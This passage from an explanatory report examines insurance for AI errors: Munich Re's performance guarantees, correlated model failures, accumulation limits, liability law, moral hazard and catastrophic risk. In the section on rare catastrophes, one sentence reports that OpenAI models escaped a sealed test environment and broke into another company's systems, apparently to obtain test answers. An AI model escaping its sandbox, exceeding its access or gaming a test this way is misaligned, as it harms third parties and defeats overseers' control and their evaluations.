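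*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions. The typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from separate research. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome produces errors in every forecast. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors, but it compared only 46 questions, and at least one of its comparisons was not statistically significant.

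Putting 0.77 into the formula above would be a mistake, because these researchers gave every model the same questions. An insurer's clients use their models for different jobs, so their losses should be less closely related than these errors. Under a threshold trigger, the insurer's main worry is that many applications will get worse at the same time, for instance after a provider updates their underlying model, and none of the four studies measured this.

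### What the public market covers

Leung and colleagues found no product that covers this kind of loss across many insurers' customers. Three people independently judged whether the public material for each of 26 products and exclusions included each of 55 threats, excluded it, left the matter unclear or took no position. Language models helped find sources, but the human coders made the decisions. When they still disagreed, they used the more cautious code.

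Of the 1,430 combinations, 969 had no clear public position. The coders marked 53% of the other 461 as covered, 28% as silent and 20% as excluded. The 53% figure is probably too high because the coders relied on public descriptions instead of the contracts, and the researchers call it an upper bound.

The researchers concluded that dependence on a few foundation models was the only threat in their catalogue that poses a new problem for insurability. A provider's failure could affect all its customers at once. The possible total loss grows with the number of customers, and no one would pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. Catastrophe bonds pay investors interest, but the investors lose money if a defined disaster occurs. Investors don't yet buy these bonds for AI, partly because a faulty model update has no obvious measure of severity like a hurricane's wind speed.

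Leung and colleagues expect simpler measures to come first, such as AI providers promising to compensate customers for certain claims, and businesses keeping a second model in reserve. A reserve model should help if the first provider has an outage or a bad update, but the evidence on shared errors suggests it would help less with questions that both models get wrong.

They also looked at how aiSure might contain these losses. Its premium rises with the volume of use, each guarantee has its own limit, and clients report regularly, which could reveal a cluster of problems early. The researchers worked from Munich Re's public materials and treat these points as hypotheses about the contracts. In the example above, the insurer can still lose $100 million even though every policy has a maximum loss of $1 million, so it would also need a limit on the total it insures on any one foundation model,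 like the limit Bärnreuther described for fraud models.

### How large a loss insurers could bear

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's AI agent, but not an AI provider's error that led to a thousand losses at once. Tom's Hardware reported his remarks in *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*.

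Other insurers already act on this concern. Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents but excluded events that could cause "widespread" losses. Mosaic, now Munich Re's partner, refused to cover large language models such as ChatGPT because it found their outputs too unpredictable to underwrite.

Berger put Munich Re's highest limit at €50 million per model, and HSB gives Munich Re's net result for 2025 as €6.1 billion. If about 120 policies with that limit all paid out in full, they would use up the year's profit. Munich Re hasn't published how many of its policies depend on the same foundation model.

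AIUC's report describes a scenario, not a forecast, in which a severe event causes direct losses of around $100 billion. Kalinich co-wrote the report, so it doesn't independently confirm his view. The report compares the danger with the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost insurers more than $40 billion and led them to restrict terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic also warned prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

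Raphael Troitzsch of Boston Consulting Group is more optimistic. In Intelligent Insurer's *Insurers risk ‘silent AI’ without exposure visibility*, he said accumulation is "manageable if you can surface it" and advised insurers to start with specific risks and defined limits, much as Berger's team does. But silent policies make accumulation hard to see, because an insurer that never asked its customers about AI won't know which of them use the same model. For losses too large for private insurers, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that the US Congress prepare a federal backstop similar to the one for nuclear accidents.

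## Whether insurance and liability law make AI more reliable

Berger and his colleagues argue that insurance can reduce AI's errors as well as cover the losses they cause. An insurer that pays when a model fails has good reason to inspect the model before insuring it, charge less if it is reliable, and require the client to keep monitoring it. If many insurers set the same conditions, these may become standards that other developers follow too.

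### From technical review to shared standards

Berger himself has argued for review and pricing. He told Computer Weekly in 2024 that the technical review requires the customer's cooperation and transparency. According to Emerj's *AI Regulation and Risk Management in 2024*, a summary of a January 2025 podcast, he said that companies had asked Munich Re which data science techniques would make their models insurable. A company that acts on the answer improves its model before buying cover. The summary gives no example of a model that changed this way.

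He said the premium depends on how much error the policy allows, how stable the model is, and how much money the client loses when the model exceeds the allowed error. He also called the premium a signal of what a risk costs. Suppose one model would earn a company $50,000 a year more than another but cost $80,000 a year more to insure. The premium gives the company a reason to choose the safer model even if the company's managers know little about machine learning.

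Munich Re's 2024 paper on generative AI, which doesn't name Berger, states the monitoring requirement most clearly. It also suggests that insurers' risk assessments could produce industry standards "without unnecessary overregulation". Berger emphasized public bodies more. He recommended the risk management standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and he expected regulation to push companies towards standard practice, as it had in cybersecurity.

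### The seat-belt comparison

Von Gablenz told NBC News, in *Insurance companies are trying to avoid big payouts by making AI safer*, that insurers' demands had driven the broad adoption of seat belts and that "insurance can play the same role for AI".

Insurers helped make cars safer. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* recounts that in 1959 US insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rated how well cars protected people in crashes and lobbied for airbags. It credits this work with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Better roads, emergency medicine and government rules also contributed, including a federal requirement for seat belts in new cars from 1968. The history is better evidence that insurers helped alongside regulators than that they drove the change.

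Car insurers also had advantages that AI insurers lack. They covered most of the cars on the road, crashes were hard to hide, and the institute published its ratings. Munich Re's review of a client's model is private, so other developers learn little from it. AIUC's certification scheme for AI agents is a closer parallel. It covers six areas, including security and reliability, and a consortium of 50 backers is helping to develop it, but companies join the scheme voluntarily.

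### Berger on regulation and governance

In an April 2025 podcast, Berger said that the EU sets rules before problems occur, while the US often works out its rules through lawsuits, according to Emerj's *Global AI Regulations and Their Impact on Industry Leaders*. The EU's AI Act grades its requirements by risk, banning some uses and placing heavier duties on others. According to a separate summary of the episode, also titled *Global AI Regulations and Their Impact on Industry Leaders* (2025), he thought that despite the industry's complaints, the Act could encourage adoption by making the legal consequences clearer.

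He also thought lawsuits could provide clarity. His example was Air Canada, which had to honour its chatbot's false statement even though it hadn't built the underlying model. Berger wants responsibility for such errors to fall on the companies that adopt AI, and perhaps on developers, rather than on the people affected. But developers have limited their share by contract. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A developer may therefore pay little when its model fails, even though it is best placed to fix the model.

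Berger describes AI governance as operational risk management. He says a company should decide in advance how many errors it can accept, such as how many good parts a factory can scrap because a model labels them defective. If the model exceeds that limit, the company can collect more data, add a second model to filter the first one's output, insure the remaining risk or drop the project. Berger expects companies to go beyond legal requirements where the remaining risk is too high.

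He also prefers small models built for one task because they are easier to test. He cited a 2023 update to GPT-4 as a warning about large models, saying that errors on some tasks jumped from under 5% to over 90% afterwards. Those figures match the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that tested whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would show the same jump in errors without having become worse at telling primes from other numbers. Insurers could therefore treat the example as a warning about narrow tests as well as updates.

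### Why unclear liability is hard to insure

A liability insurer has to predict what courts will do as well as how often the model will fail. Roughly,

expected claims = harmful errors × chance of a lawsuit × chance of losing × average damages,

plus legal costs. Test data help only with the first term. Suppose a model makes 100 harmful errors a year, each victim sues, and each successful claim costs $10,000. The insurer pays $200,000 if the victims win 20% of their cases and $800,000 if they win 80%, although the model's error rate is the same.

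Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* explains why the chance of losing a lawsuit is so uncertain. A victim usually has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts haven't settled how careful an AI system or its developer must be. Causation is hard to prove because a model can act in ways its developer didn't foresee and can't explain. Several companies may also have contributed to the system, for instance by supplying the foundation model, the training data or the final application. When nobody can establish what went wrong, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. Resolving these questions takes expert witnesses, so even a successful defence is expensive.

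Munich Re's performance covers avoid most of this uncertainty because they don't depend on fault. Its covers for discrimination and copyright are still exposed to it, because a court decides those cases.

### The lawsuits up to 2024

*Mind the Gap* analysed 137 AI-related lawsuits, dating back to 2004, that researchers at George Washington University had listed by February 2024. Early cases often concerned due process or privacy. Discrimination claims, many about housing, rose in 2018 and 2019. Injury claims followed in 2020, mainly over Tesla's Autopilot. Copyright and defamation cases increased after ChatGPT appeared. Drawing on his team's analysis, Berger said in the Computer Weekly interview that the number of lawsuits had grown steadily and their causes had become more varied.

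The count is a weak basis for pricing. Volunteers maintained the database, so it may have missed cases. Munich Re couldn't estimate typical damages because most of the lawsuits hadn't finished. No one knew how many uses of AI the 137 cases came from.

Later figures show rapid growth, although they use different definitions from the earlier series. CSIS cites a Wolfe Research estimate that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against US businesses in 2025, up 140% in a year.

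### The law in December 2026

Europe now offers less of the certainty that Berger welcomed. According to CSIS, the AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models that August. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Transparency rules followed in August 2026. But an amending law postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

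The Act also has few rules on who compensates victims. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to address this in 2022 but formally withdrew it in July 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and it treats software and AI as products, so a victim has to prove a defect but not carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim under it for injury, damage to their property and loss of data, but not for pure financial loss, which is mostly what Munich Re's performance covers address. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor quoted by CSIS, thinks the revision keeps the limits that made the original directive "largely ineffective".

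In the US, both companies that use AI and companies that supply it have faced legal claims. In 2023 a tutoring company that had used AI to screen applicants paid $365,000 to settle an age discrimination case. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending class action over hiring, the defendant is the company that supplied the screening software. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a copyright case, while Air Canada's chatbot cost it 812 Canadian dollars. An insurer can't get a useful average from losses that differ this much in kind and size, so a policy for "AI liability" in general is much harder to price than one for a particular task.

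### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test of whether insurers can make a fast-changing technology safer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude that cyber insurers' efforts did little to reduce their customers' risk.

They give several reasons. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, so insurers lacked figures on how often attacks happened and what they cost. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires that didn't show how well a company had set up its defences, then based premiums mainly on revenue or industry. A company that spent more on security often got no discount. Some insurers' lawyers discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards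 had failed, because the record might help somebody sue.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have since improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on requiring certain protections, such as a second login step. Trout also argues that cyber insurance's overall pricing must be about right because the business is profitable, and that even crude premiums discourage risk if they rise as a company uses more AI. This is a fair defence of the business, but profit is weak evidence of better security because an insurer can also become profitable by raising prices or covering less. Trout, who now works for AIUC, agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurance won't improve safety without help from public policy.

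Munich Re's performance cover avoids some of the problems that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. The team tests the model itself instead of relying on a questionnaire, and the client's log records how it performs later. Since payment doesn't depend on fault, neither side gains much by hiding the cause of a failure, an advantage the liability covers lack.

However, a larger market could weaken the review. Schwarcz and Wolff expect customers and brokers to press for quick assessments, as they did in cyber insurance. Munich Re examines each case individually, but according to its FAQ, the team has also developed methods to price a model's performance risk automatically and in real time. Automatic pricing should make cover cheaper and could still reward good performance, but it wouldn't reveal a badly labelled dataset or a neglected retraining process until the errors had started.

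Munich Re doesn't appear to have published a comparison of clients' models before and after they bought cover. Berger told Risk & Insurance that he had not really seen a loss caused by a data science mistake. That is encouraging, but it may only be because the team turns careless developers away. Insured models could then be better than average even if insurance had improved none of them.

### Moral hazard

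Insurance can also make a company less careful. In an invented example, a vendor expects to pay customers $500,000 a year under its guarantee. Better monitoring would cost $100,000 and cut those payments to $200,000.

| Vendor's position | Change in payments or premium | Cost of monitoring | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uninsured | saves $300,000 | $100,000 | gains $200,000 |
| Fully insured, fixed premium | saves nothing | $100,000 | loses $100,000 |
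| Fully insured, premium falls by $200,000 | saves $200,000 | $100,000 | gains $100,000 |

The insurer can afford the discount in the last row because its payments fall by $300,000. But it has to be able to check that the monitoring takes place, or the vendor could claim the discount without doing the monitoring.

Munich Re's one-year policies should limit the problem, because a vendor whose model deteriorates can expect a higher premium or no renewal. Paying out only when errors exceed a threshold also helps, since it leaves ordinary errors uninsured.

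According to the FAQ, a guarantee can shorten a vendor's sales process by replacing the customer's trial of the product, known as a proof of concept (POC): "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?" Skipping the trial saves time, but a trial on the customer's own data might reveal a weakness that Munich Re's review missed. If many customers skip their trials, a single review by the insurer replaces many independent checks.

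Trout argues that, despite moral hazard, insurance can reduce harm when companies were taking too little care to begin with. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets only part of the benefit because the neighbours' houses become safer too, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street gets nearly all of it. The argument applies best to safety research that many AI companies could use. Insurance has less to correct when a fraud-detection vendor already pays for its own errors.

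### A contract that requires a safer threshold

In *Algorithmic Insurance*, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021) work out how an insurance policy could directly change a model's behaviour. They study models that give each case a score and flag it if the score reaches a decision threshold. With a lower threshold, the model misses fewer real cases but raises more false alarms.

Their main example is AI that reads mammograms. A missed cancer that leads to litigation costs nearly $1 million on average, while a false alarm costs about $1,200 in follow-up care. If every missed cancer cost $1 million, a model that minimised average cost would flag a patient whenever the probability of cancer, p, satisfied

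p × $1,000,000 > (1 − p) × $1,200,

which means whenever p exceeded about 0.12%. A model set up to be right as often as possible would wait until p reached 50%. The real gap is smaller because most missed cancers don't end in a lawsuit.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki minimise conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. To be covered under their contract, a developer must use the threshold that makes this loss lowest. In the mammography study, thresholds chosen for accuracy produced worst-case losses 77% higher in routine screening and 297% higher in diagnostic use. The contract most benefited developers whose thresholds had been badly wrong. A strict requirement left some developers whose thresholds were already partly right worse off, so the researchers recommend some flexibility.

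These results come from a model, not from policies anyone has sold. They assume that the insurer can see and enforce the threshold, that it knows how large the losses could be, and that conditions don't change abruptly during the contract. The first assumption is reasonable if the client shares its logs, but the third did not hold in the sudden shifts that caused some of Munich Re's claims.

A new threshold also doesn't make the model better at recognising cancer. The model misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms, which is probably a good exchange here but means more healthy women face further tests. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki find that once a model has deteriorated, only retraining, and not a new threshold, can restore its original level of risk.

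### Who wants the cover

Insurers' conditions will matter only if enough companies buy policies. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% saw a need for cover against AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it.

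Those answers probably overstate sales, because respondents could say yes without having to buy anything. The Geneva Association, which commissioned the survey, is also the insurance industry's think tank. A more useful finding is that demand was higher among companies with greater exposure and more severe past failures. Jia and colleagues see this as a possible sign of adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy. If an insurer can't tell them apart from the rest, it has to charge everyone more, and the safer companies leave. Munich Re's technical review is therefore essential to the business whether or not it improves any models.

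### Rare catastrophes

Berger's method works best for errors that are common enough to measure in tests. If a model has no catastrophic failures in n independent tests, its true rate of catastrophic failure could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300 catastrophes in a million uses. Running far more tests would lower this limit, but it wouldn't cover situations that nobody had thought to include.

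Some failures are so unlike errors on a fixed task that an insurer couldn't price them from a model's scores. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

Policy limits also weaken the incentive. Under a policy with Berger's highest limit, €50 million, Munich Re would pay the same whether the model caused a loss of €50 million or €5 billion. The policy gives Munich Re a strong financial reason to prevent the first €50 million of damage, but none to prevent the rest. The AI company may also have no financial reason to prevent further damage if the damages it owed would bankrupt it.

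Trout thinks insurers could do more if they took on a larger share of catastrophic risk, because they would then have to study how disasters might happen instead of waiting for claims. The precedent is nuclear power, where insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation. Their estimate proved roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated one in 20,000. Trout proposes a mutual insurer owned jointly by the AI companies, with compulsory cover as a fallback.

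CSIS points out that the US has about a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, whereas companies have built foundation models into millions of business processes. The nuclear comparison therefore suits the few companies that develop the most powerful models better than the many that use them. A mutual insurer might inspect those developers closely, but the developers' insurance cover is still small. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for emerging AI risks.

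Gillian Hadfield, an economist and AI researcher interviewed by NBC News, is helping to propose state laws under which governments would set acceptable levels of risk and authorise private evaluators to check whether AI companies meet them. Unlike an insurer, an evaluator wouldn't normally have to pay for the losses if it missed a fault. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather start with compulsory reporting. They and Trout support California's 2025 law requiring large AI developers to report their risks and safeguards. Such reports would give insurers some of the data they lacked when they began selling cyber cover.
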